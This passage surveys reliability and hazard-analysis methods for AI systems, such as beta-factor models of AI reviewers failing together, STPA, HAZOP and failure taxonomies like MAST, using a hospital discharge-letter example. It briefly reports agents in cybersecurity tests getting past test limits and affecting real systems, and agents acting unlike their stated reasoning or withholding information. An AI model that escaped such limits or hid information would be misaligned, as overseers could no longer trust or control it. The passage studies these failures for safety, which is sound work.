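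Teams can't name every shared cause, so engineers often use a rougher method, Fleming's beta-factor model. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems. The model splits the failures of each component in a redundant group into independent failures and common-cause failures, which disable the whole group. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that are common-cause.

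Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems. If each of k reviewers misses an error with probability p, then:

P(all miss) = βp + (1 − βp) × qᵏ, where q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp)

The first term is the chance of a shared miss, and q is the chance that a reviewer misses the error independently when there is no shared miss. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays where it is. For reviewers who each miss 10% of errors:

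| β | Two reviewers both miss | Limit with ever more reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a β of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate at which errors get past two reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander also give a formula by which n reviewers whose misses have a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. If ρ is 0.5, no group is worth more than two independent reviewers.

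### One model checking another

Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a common-mode share of 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family, but they did not measure it. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without support for conditional independence, and the experiment they cite suggests that such support is often lacking.

In that experiment, from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of AI agents 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy. The first agent handed over to the second, and ordinary code scored both. The first agent always ran on the same small Mistral model, while the second ran on that model, a weaker Mistral model, or a model from another company. The percentages below come from their counts.

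| Model behind the second agent | Both would fail if independent | Both failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 15% | 36% |
| Different model, same company | 20% | 38% |
| Different model, different company | 14% | 33% |

When the two agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using different models significantly weakened the association between their failures, but using models from different companies made no consistent further difference.

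Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the model is the variable that matters. That seems too strong a reading of the table, because models from different companies also failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. Much of the overlap must come from something other than a shared model. The handover may explain some of it, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But the pattern also appeared in two smaller arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work, so the handover can't be the whole explanation. Some tasks are probably hard for every model.

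The experiment is also only indirect evidence about checking, because neither agent was assigned to find the other's mistakes. The models were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks. Failures became much rarer with a stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent, but both agents still failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

Other studies also point to two separate causes of joint failure, shared components and shared difficulty. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of one model judge a teammate in the card game Hanabi. All three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as expected from independent errors for Claude models, and 3.5 times as often for GPT-5.4-mini. Mixing different models removed the excess that came from using copies, but not the excess from shared difficulty. People show the same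 effect without sharing any components. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Shared evidence can also cause agents to fail together. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three agents, each about 82% accurate, to decide how prediction markets had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate, but voting added only about one percentage point. When one agent failed, the others often failed on the same question, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

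*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of changing the model and changing the evidence source separately. An AI agent proposed an action, such as changing a database, and two model calls had to approve it. In some scenarios, the agent had read out-of-date data. When two different models voted on evidence from the same upstream source as the agent's, they approved 62.9% of unsafe actions. When one of them read an independent source, they approved 22.9%. Overall, changing the source lowered the approval rate for unsafe actions by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model lowered it by about 11.

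These figures come from small, error-prone models on a benchmark designed to include stale sources, and a check on financial documents did not reproduce the effect of the source. Still, the result is what we would expect from the discharge tree. An AI reviewer that compared each draft with the record and caught 80% of copying mistakes would lower the total from 11.6 to about 8.7 wrong doses per 10,000. Even a perfect reviewer of this kind would leave 8, because those errors are in the record itself.

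### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Fault trees and event trees are tools of probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts identify hazards, model the sequences of events that lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) revises this practice for general-purpose AI systems and the harm they might do to society.

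The first step is aspect-oriented hazard analysis, in which assessors go through a taxonomy of aspects instead of picking from a list of familiar dangers. The taxonomy has four categories: the system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (roughly, what its surroundings let it do) and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors ask what hazards could arise if the system is good at it, what could arise if the system is bad at it, and how the aspect might combine with others.

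Assessors next trace risk pathways, the causal chains from an aspect of the system to a harm. They work forwards from the system, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook turns the estimates into a report card.

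A hospital could apply the idea to its drafting assistant if it let the assistant write to the patient's record as well as read it. Working forwards from this new affordance reveals a path that the earlier tree lacks. The assistant miscopies a dose and writes it into the record, and the next draft agrees with the record. The doctor can then no longer catch the copying mistake, because it looks like an outdated entry.

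Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, raise the more basic difficulty that probabilistic risk assessment assumes people can identify and specify most failure modes in advance. That is reasonable for a reactor, which has well-understood parts and operating limits. It is less reasonable for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings and have opaque decision logic. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error in their output. Experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities, and current methods can't handle all the interacting variables.

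Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of this. They note that nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid, and that fine-tuning or a new release can change how it behaves. They also think an AI system can find failure paths that no diagram shows. The two groups differ mainly in how much they think existing tools can do. Jackson and colleagues call the adapted framework robust and defensible, but consider the wider problem of modelling AI risks unsolved.

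The difficulty matters more for a workflow when the AI system has more routes to the harm. Jackson and colleagues are concerned with catastrophic misuse, such as AI-enabled cyber or biological attacks, and with loss of control. The discharge assistant can only draft a letter. The basic event in its tree is "the draft gives a different dose from the record", whatever the reason, so the hospital can count these errors without listing all the ways a language model can go wrong. An agent that can also message patients and change prescriptions has more routes, and its owners may not foresee them all. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past the limits of the test and affected real systems.

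### Trees without reliable numbers

A hospital that trusts none of its figures can still learn from the tree. The cut sets don't depend on the exact probabilities, and some comparisons need very little information. The pharmacist's miss rate is the same in both branches, so it cancels out, and failure B causes more wrong doses than failure A whenever outdated records are more than 0.3 times as common as copying mistakes. Ward staff might be able to judge that without knowing either rate.

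An analyst can also use ranges instead of single values. Bhardwaj and colleagues start from classical bounds that hold no matter how closely two failures are related. For instance, the probability that both happen can't exceed the smaller of their separate probabilities. The doctor and the pharmacist therefore both miss a copying mistake between 0% and 20% of the time, which puts the total between 8 and 20 wrong doses per 10,000 letters. The hurried analyst's answer of 6 is below that range.

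Bounds of this kind are often too wide to be useful. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence is an alternative, but it can give wrong answers, as a simulation by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows. A standard model produced lower limits on reliability that should have held in 95% of runs, but they held in 36% of runs with 250 tasks and 1% of runs with 2,000. The limits held less often with more tasks because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

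*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses ranges together with a model of how failures combine. Three AI models read the official hazard statements for chemical substances from saved web pages, and a majority vote decided the answer.

| Arrangement | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
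| Majority vote, if the voting step itself fails 0.1% of the time | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, if the voting step itself fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |

These rates are all imprecise, but a designer can see that voting has no clear advantage over the best model and that an unreliable voting step would remove most of its advantage over the middle model. The ranges are probably too narrow, since the test covered only nine substances with ten runs each. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted by substance instead of by run, the ranges overlapped too much to distinguish the vote from the best model any longer.

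Using ranges doesn't resolve the objection about unforeseen failures, because a branch that nobody thought of still counts as zero, however wide the ranges on the others. CSIRO adds that each tree examines only one top event and that trees capture time poorly. The tree for a wrong dose has no place for a letter that leaves the drug out, or for a correct letter that reaches the pharmacy two days late, so someone has to think of those harms before anyone can work back from them.

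## Building scenarios from deviations and from who controls what

Scenario methods help people think of harms and causes that a fault tree would otherwise leave out. An analyst takes a step or a decision, asks a fixed set of questions about it, and turns the worrying answers into short accounts of how harm could occur. Depending on the method, the questions concern either deviations from the intended design or who controls what.

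Leveson and the engineers who share her approach begin with accidents in which nothing broke, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. In her theory, safety is a property of the whole system that emerges from how people, software and equipment interact. Someone or something has to control the system to keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a Dutch warning system that uses a simple statistical model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. An audit might find the model's accuracy acceptable, but a baby could still die because a clinician misreads an imperfect alert or trusts it too much. Examining the model alone would not reveal that danger.

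This is a better argument against auditing models in isolation than against FMEA. FMEA can include both the model's error and the physician's mistake, but only in separate rows. An analyst who follows Leveson starts with the relation between the two.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas turned the theory into a method called system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which a team repeats as the system changes.

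The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the discharge letter, the main loss is harm to a patient. One hazard is a patient at home with tablets or instructions that differ from the treatment the consultant intends, and another is a patient at home without a drug they need. The team also draws a boundary around what it can control. The hospital can change its record system and ward routines, but it has little control over what patients do with old tablets at home.

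The next step is a diagram of the control structure. A controller is a person, organisation or piece of software that decides what happens to something else. It issues control actions and receives feedback, and it acts on a process model, meaning its picture of the current state of affairs. Part of the structure for the letter, written as a table, looks like this:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
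|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Working conditions on the ward | Set staffing and rules for review | Incident reports, discharge times |
| Consultant | The patient's treatment | Sets the dose | Examinations, blood results |
| Doctor | The letter | Signs, corrects or rejects it | The draft, the record |
| Pharmacist | The supply of tablets | Dispenses, or queries the letter | The letter |

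One weakness is that the consultant's decision reaches the doctor only through the record and the pharmacist only through the letter. Failure B, the outdated record, is a flaw in the doctor's process model, because the doctor believes the record is up to date.

In the third step, the team asks when each control action would be unsafe. In the last step, the team develops loss scenarios, which describe how each unsafe control action could come about. The team then uses these scenarios to derive safety constraints, the rules the system has to enforce.

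### When a signature is unsafe

A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, set out in a standard form. For the doctor's signature, they might give:

| Type | Unsafe signature |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A patient whose dose has changed goes home without a signed letter and carries on with the old tablets |
| Given when unsafe | The doctor signs a letter with a dose that the consultant doesn't intend |
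| Given too early, too late or out of order | The doctor signs before the consultant's ward round, and the consultant then changes the dose |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doctor withdraws a letter to correct it and nobody signs the new version, or the patient stays three more days and the old letter remains valid |

Duration matters most for actions that last, such as braking. It is still worth considering for a signature, which takes a second to write but gives an approval that lasts. The types overlap a little, which does no harm because they are meant to prompt ideas.

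Failures A and B both belong under "given when unsafe". STPA separates them only in the final step, when the team asks why the doctor would sign such a letter. The early signature is different from both, and the team could develop it into this loss scenario:

- At 8:30 the assistant drafts the letter with 5 mg of apixaban, which is the correct dose at that time.
- At 8:45 the doctor compares the draft with the record, finds no difference and signs. The software sends the letter to the pharmacy.
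- At 10:30 the consultant sees a new kidney result and lowers the dose to 2.5 mg. A nurse enters the change at once.
- No message about the change reaches the doctor, who regards the letter as finished. The pharmacist sees an ordinary dose and dispenses it.
- At 14:00 the patient goes home with twice the intended dose.

The model copied the dose correctly, the doctor checked it properly, and the record was accurate all morning, but the doctor received no feedback after signing. The team should also look higher up the control structure. Doctors may be signing before the ward round because managers want beds free by noon.

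The team can derive from this scenario the safety constraint that a signed letter must not remain valid after anyone changes the patient's drugs. The record system could enforce it by cancelling the signature, recalling the letter from the pharmacy and alerting the doctor. The hospital can test this by changing a fictitious patient's dose after the doctor signs the letter, then trying to dispense from the old letter.

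The constraint does not address failure B, in which the consultant's change never reaches the record. That failure needs a second constraint, for instance that the doctor must not sign until the consultant has confirmed the drug list. The four questions also need to be asked about each new control action. For example, a cancellation could arrive after the patient has left. If cancellations are frequent, doctors may start to sign again without reading.

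Analysts also look for safe control actions that are not carried out properly. For example, the doctor might correct the dose and sign, but the pharmacy might print a version that its computer saved ten minutes earlier.

A careful FMEA team could have added a row for "letter signed too early", but the worksheet would not have prompted it to. An STPA team has to ask about timing for every control action.

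### Guide words for the drafting step

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses a different set of prompts. The method comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) summarises it. A team of experts divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and lists the attributes that matter at each node. In a chemical plant, a node might be a pipe and an attribute its flow. The team then combines each attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as" and "other than" to identify possible deviations, such as "no flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would help.

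For the drafting step, the intention might be that the draft lists every drug the patient should take, with its dose. Four guide words give:

| Guide word and attribute | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No drug list | The draft has no list of drugs | The software can't open the record |
| Part of the drug list | The draft leaves out one of eight drugs | The drug appears only in a scanned note |
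| Drugs as well as those intended | The draft includes a drug that the consultant stopped last week | The model uses an older note |
| A dose other than the one intended | The draft gives 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg | The model picks up a number from an older note |

The table also helps the hospital decide how the doctor should check the draft. A doctor who checks each drug in the draft against the record can find the stopped drug and the wrong dose, but they are likely to miss the omitted drug because it isn't in the draft. To find it, they have to go through the record and check whether each drug is in the draft.

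HAZOP is based on the assumption that problems arise only through deviations from the intended design, so whether a failure counts as a deviation depends on how the team words the intention. Failure B is an "other than" deviation if the draft is meant to give the doses the patient should take, but it isn't a deviation if the draft is only meant to repeat the record. Leveson would object to the assumption, because the intended design was often the problem in the accidents that concern her.

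### Systems that learn

Both methods are older than today's AI systems, and researchers have adapted them to products that contain a trained model. Many causes of failure lie in how developers built the model, and an analyst doesn't see that by studying the finished product in use.

For HAZOP, Qi and colleagues divide the system into three levels: the whole product, the development of the model, and the model's internal layers. Their example is an underwater robot that has to find its dock. At the product level, the guide words work much as they do in a factory. For "no action", the team asks what happens if the camera sends no data and the current pushes the robot off course, and one remedy is a second, sound-based guidance system. At the development level, they redefine some guide words. "Less" means less data instead of less water, and "part of" means an incomplete structure, definition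 or setting. A labelling mistake at this level is a "latent hazard" because it can't damage anything directly but may make the finished robot misjudge what it sees.

STPA had a similar gap. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on STPA for learning systems. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system's operation, and none looked inside the machine-learning model. They therefore proposed DeepSTPA, which adds developers and the model's layers to the control structure, and tried it on an automatic emergency brake that had learned by trial and error in simulation. Ordinary STPA can identify that the brake doesn't give the correct signal. With DeepSTPA, the analyst can trace this back to a developer who left something out of the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training.

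They rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than STPA, but also slower and more difficult. These are verbal ratings of their own method, so they are weak evidence of how many more dangers another team would find. A hospital could still borrow the idea by asking its vendor who decided what counted as a good draft during training, and whether leaving out a drug counted as a serious error.

### What *From Silos to Systems* adds

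Rismani and colleagues' method, PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems), keeps the four steps of STPA but changes what analysts consider at each one. They developed it on the sepsis warning, software that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the insulin case, the lead author met with two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

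The losses in PHASE include more than injury and damage. Those for the sepsis warning include wasted time, harm to a physician's reputation and loss of patient privacy, and those for the image generators include a loss of creativity. Analysts also draw the boundaries around the processes of building and using a model instead of around the model itself. Developers can choose the data and the design, but they have little direct control over what the model learns from them.

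The same software can play different roles in the control structure. The sepsis warning is feedback if physicians are free to ignore it, but it effectively becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. The discharge assistant's role could change in a similar way, even if its code stayed the same. If managers asked doctors to explain in writing every dose they change in a draft, accepting the draft would be easier than correcting it, and the assistant would gain some control over the letter.

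PHASE also covers a wider range of unsafe control actions. Some result from malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that releases too little insulin. Others result from poor design choices, misuse, or bad coordination, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements shortly before a launch.

Its most useful addition for a hospital is probably a class of loss scenario in which the system changes but the safeguards stay the same. For example, a vendor might update the discharge assistant. The old version often got the timing of doses wrong, so the doctors learned to check the timing. If the new version gets the timing right but sometimes merges two similar drugs, the doctors will be looking for the wrong error because their understanding of the assistant, which STPA calls their process model, is out of date.

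Tracing a problem back through the control structure can also show who can fix it. Rismani and colleagues distinguish among misdiagnoses that start with missing data, with a weakness in the model, and with a clinician who doesn't understand the alert. Several of these causes can combine, and then no single repair is enough.

They acknowledge that arrows for control and feedback are a crude way to describe people who decide something together or influence each other. Analysts also bring their own values and can leave out the awkward social parts. Comparing lists from several different analysts would help, but the method already takes time and expertise. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, so the method's usefulness for agents has yet to be shown.

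### Following a failure from machine to person and back

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, focus on the points where a person and an AI system exchange information. "Left shifting" means doing the analysis earlier in a project, while the design is still easy to change. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine in separate lanes.
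2. Mark every point where information crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failure modes to each crossing.
4. Make those failure modes specific to the job.
5. Trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from two "lenses". With the human-intent lens, the analyst asks whether people will use the output as the designer meant, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. With the machine-behaviour lens, the analyst asks about accuracy, bias, variability (whether the same input gives the same output), stability (whether a small change in input causes a large change in output), uncertainty, and robustness near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

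Their example is an invented air-traffic system in which an AI assistant recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. One failure mode is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. Tracing this back gives two possible causes, unusual input data or a queue that keeps changing when the input changes slightly. Tracing it forward gives two opposite outcomes. The controller may accept the recommendation without understanding it, or may learn after several such episodes to ignore the assistant altogether. A remedy for one outcome could make the other worse. For example, telling controllers to trust the assistant would discourage them from ignoring it but encourage them to accept recommendations they don't understand.

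A system's design can reduce or amplify the effects of a failure as they pass from one step to the next. If the discharge assistant lists the drugs in a different order each time it drafts a letter, the variation is harmless in itself, but it can cause harm if the doctor's check depends on comparing two lists quickly. Sorting both lists in the same order would prevent that.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but do not test it, and they offer no fixed procedure for the tracing. For now, the method is useful as a set of questions to ask wherever an AI system hands something to a person.

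### A lighter method for an organisation

Few organisations have anyone trained in STPA or HAZOP. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) is for the people who introduce AI tools at work. It comes from a team in the UK Cabinet Office that built Assist, a generative AI tool for government communicators in more than 200 organisations. The team uses "hidden" risks to mean unintended consequences of ordinary, well-meant decisions, which people tend to overlook until they become serious.

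The toolkit sorts these risks into six categories and gives prompt questions for each. A hospital could adapt the questions to its discharge assistant:

| Category | Question for the discharge assistant |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance | Will doctors have time to check drafts at the end of a night shift? |
| Task-tool mismatch | Will staff also use it to answer questions about drug interactions? |
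| Perceptions, emotions and signalling | Will staff conclude that managers care more about speed than accuracy? |
| Workflow and organisational challenges | Will junior doctors still be able to write a drug list when the software is down? |
| Ethics | If drafts are worse for some groups of patients, how soon would anyone notice? |
| Human connection and technological overreliance | Will doctors stop talking to colleagues they used to consult? |

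The question about colleagues could matter for failure B. A doctor who wrote the letter by hand may have phoned the consultant with a query and heard in passing that the dose had changed. If the assistant makes that call unnecessary, outdated records will go unnoticed more often, even though neither the model nor the record-keeping has become worse. An analyst who mapped only the official workflow would probably leave out the call.

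The toolkit has five steps. The hospital would first set up a working group with different kinds of expertise, perhaps a ward doctor, a pharmacist, a nurse, someone from IT and someone who runs training. The group would then go through the toolkit's prompts and write down every risk it can think of, however unlikely. It should also find out how people really use the tool. The Assist team surveyed and interviewed users and read a random sample of their anonymised prompts, and found that many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans. The team could then ask whether Assist was good at those tasks.

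Next, the group ranks the risks by expected likelihood and severity. The Assist team started with over 100 and reduced them to 33 in workshops. Then the group decides how to monitor and reduce each one, preferably with a named person in charge of each category. Under Government Communications' advice, a group that relies on a doctor to check the draft would make sure the doctor has the expertise, time and authority to challenge it. Finally, the group keeps meeting to review the risks, which the Assist team does for 45 minutes every fortnight.

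The prompts are easy to use, but loose enough that two groups could answer the same question and identify quite different risks. A group with no pharmacist might not think of the pharmacy. The ranking rests on guesses about likelihood and impact, which the toolkit describes as hard to anticipate. The Assist team later revised its first list of 33 risks, demoting risks that hadn't materialised and adding new ones.

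### Scenarios by the thousand

A language model can write scenarios much faster than a working group can. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 jobs from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five ways in which using an AI agent for each task could go wrong. (Other researchers have had language models carry out STPA itself.)

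To avoid vague answers, they gave the model a framework with three layers: what the agent can do, how people interact with it, and what happens to the organisation and society. The model also had to label each scenario by severity and by whether the agent helped a worker or replaced one. This produced 8,356 scenarios. Erroneous actions by agents, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, were the largest category at 30.6%, followed by loss of workers' skills and oversight at 21.3%.

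Forty-five workers from ten jobs then each rated ten scenarios from their own job. The average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5. Workers with the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the 450 ratings cover only about 100 scenarios, or roughly 1% of the total.

A Google model rated all 8,356 scenarios and gave an average of 4.81. A second OpenAI model rated 370 of them again, and the two models agreed on whether plausibility was positive, neutral or negative for 98.9% of these. Such high agreement is unsurprising, because an average of 4.81 means that nearly every scenario must have had a positive rating, and two models that rate almost everything positively will almost always agree.

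The ratings are decent evidence that the scenarios are believable, but they can't show what the scenarios leave out. One known gap is geopolitical and security risks. La Malfa and colleagues also collected 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents, and they had to create a category for these risks to classify the recorded cases. None of the generated scenarios belonged to that category.

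For a hospital, such a collection is most useful as a source of prompts for discussion. Someone could select the scenarios for tasks that resemble writing a discharge letter and ask ward staff which could happen on their ward.

### No frequency and no natural end

A scenario describes how something could happen, but a long list of scenarios is little evidence of how often any of them occurs. La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading their percentages as frequencies in real workplaces. A category may have 2,558 scenarios only because a language model can easily write about it. This makes it hard for a hospital with 40 plausible scenarios and enough money for three changes to decide which changes to make.

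Scenario-building also has no obvious end. An FMEA team can stop when it has worked through its map, and a fault-tree analyst can stop at events that someone can count. An STPA team can finish asking its four questions about every control action on its diagram, but each action can be unsafe in many circumstances, each circumstance can come about in many ways, and the team could always have drawn the boundary wider. The team can sensibly stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new constraints. For example, ten reasons for a late change of dose may all lead to the same constraint, that a change cancels the signature.

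Defenders of STPA reply that they leave likelihood out on purpose. For a new system, nobody has the data to estimate it, and a low guess gives the team an excuse to drop a hazard before examining it. They also argue that a worn part fails at some average rate, but software that leaves an old letter valid after a change of dose will do so every time. The designers can remove a design flaw like this, so they gain little by estimating how often it will matter.

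This argument is convincing when a constraint takes little effort, as cancelling a signature probably does, but less so when constraints compete for the same pharmacist's time. It also fits language models less well than conventional software. A model may copy a dose correctly in one draft and wrongly in the next, so the hospital can measure how often failure A occurs.

Some analysts therefore add the numbers afterwards. The survey by Qi and colleagues includes one study that combined STPA with fault trees for mobile robots and another that combined it with estimates of human reliability on ships. The hospital could do the same for the early signature, since its computers record when doctors sign letters and when anyone changes a dose. Suppose a dose changes after the signature in 1 letter in 100, and the pharmacist misses 20% of these cases, as with the other errors. That would cause 20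 wrong doses per 10,000 letters, compared with 11.6 from failures A and B together.

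## Learning failure modes from recorded failures

Every method described so far depends on what people or a language model can come up with. People tend to imagine failures they have already seen or read about, and researchers who compared FMEA lists with incident databases found that the teams had missed some of the recorded failures. The alternative is to compile the list from logs, bug reports and accounts of incidents. Every failure on such a list has already happened to someone, so nobody can dismiss it as far-fetched.

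Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this approach in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They collected records of failures in agentic workflows, in which a language model plans a task, uses tools and revises its work along the way. Of these records, 397 came from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where developers share code and report bugs. Badly formatted input caused 65 of the GitHub failures but none of those in the papers, so even someone who had read all those papers carefully could have left it off a list of failure modes.

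### From bug reports to a taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is an organised list of failure types with a definition for each. Li and colleagues built theirs in roughly six steps:

1. Collect records. Their GitHub searches found 5,313 different bug reports and proposed code changes. After filtering, 995 remained, and 467 of those contained a usable failure.
2. Split the records into single-fault episodes. One bug report can describe several failures, and several comments can describe the same one. A language model that had not seen the taxonomy proposed the splits, and the researchers checked them.
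3. Code the episodes openly, which means describing what went wrong in each one without a ready-made list. They did this with the papers first.
4. Merge and split the labels. Two labels become one if they describe the same mechanism. Failures that look alike get separate labels if they differ in cause, warning signs or remedy. The researchers then tried the list on the GitHub episodes and added a type only when several unmatched episodes shared a mechanism.
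5. Test whether coders agree. Early agreement was poor, so they rewrote the definitions and the rules for borderline cases.
6. Freeze the list once another pass finds no recurring failure without a type.

The finished taxonomy has 65 types of failure in 16 families. Coders also record the stage of the workflow, the capability involved, and whether the agent, something outside it, or both were responsible. Responsibility matters because failures that look much the same to the user can need different repairs. When a tool call fails, for example, the agent may have invented an argument, the tool may have been offline, or the tool may have returned bad output that the agent didn't check.

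### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether the agent was at fault in 100 episodes, and they agree on 85. If each blames the agent half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so κ is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If each blames the agent 90% of the time, they would agree on about 82 by chance, and κ is only 0.17.

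To test the taxonomy, a second person coded 150 GitHub episodes and 80 records from papers without seeing the earlier labels:

| Label | κ, GitHub | κ, papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the workflow | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Researchers usually call kappa values between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial agreement. For failure types on GitHub, 0.65 corresponds to roughly 70% raw agreement, so two careful coders would classify about three in ten failures differently. That is good enough for a list of prompts, but small differences in the counts of similar types mean little. Kappa also measures only consistency, and two coders who learned the same definitions can make the same mistake.

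Li and colleagues later tested the frozen list on 69 failures from 12 newer studies, and 68 fitted. This is encouraging, but less so than it sounds, because the list includes general labels for failures described in too little detail and the new failures all came from papers.

### Papers and bug reports record different failures

The two sources differ a great deal:

| Failure type | Share of records from papers | Share of GitHub episodes |
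|---|---|---|
| External tool or interface fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0% | 5.4% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Poor planning | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Failure to generalise to new cases | 4.3% | 0.1% |

Over three-quarters of the GitHub failures occurred while the agent was carrying out the task, compared with under a third of those in the papers. The papers focused more on planning, reasoning and learning. The gap in execution failures remained when Li and colleagues excluded the ten largest GitHub projects, and when they kept only the 22 papers with empirical studies of language-model agents.

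The data can't establish that researchers worry about the wrong things, because some failures are more likely to be reported than others. A crashed tool call gives the developer an error message to paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may produce a mediocre answer that nobody reports. The mix of failures also depends on the type of product. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found that crashes made up 79% of the agent-related bugs it studied in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, but only 2% of those in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A team that takes its list of failure modes from one product's bug reports may prepare for the wrong ones, so it makes sense to use several sources.

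### MAST and its 14 failure modes

The best-known taxonomy of this kind is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It covers systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. Instead of bug reports, the researchers used traces, the complete logs of what the agents wrote and did. Six experts each spent over 20 hours on 150 traces from five systems, and stopped when more reading gave no new failure modes. They arrived at 14:

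| Category | Failure modes, with shares of all failures found |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
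| Verification | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares come from 1,642 traces, most of them labelled only by a language model. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (κ = 0.77). Three experts agreed with each other even better (κ = 0.88), but only after three rounds of five traces each, with long discussions of every disagreement. People who adopt the scheme later may agree less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced MAST to four categories, and its three annotators reached only 0.62 when choosing the main category for each trace.

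MAST has helped improve ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. After the traces showed that agents often ran only superficial checks, Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall objective, and they report a 15.6% improvement in task success.

Li and colleagues compared their 65 types with the 14 in MAST and found that 63% of their GitHub episodes belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. When they examined 50 episodes individually, the share was 78%. They did the mapping themselves, and the gap reflects differences in scope more than quality. The traces behind MAST come from benchmark tasks in coding, mathematics and general assistance, and MAST focuses on failures that better system design could prevent. It doesn't cover outside services suddenly changing their interfaces, for example, which is a common problem on GitHub. But it makes finer distinctions about how agents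 work together.

### A 15-mode taxonomy built from other people's evidence

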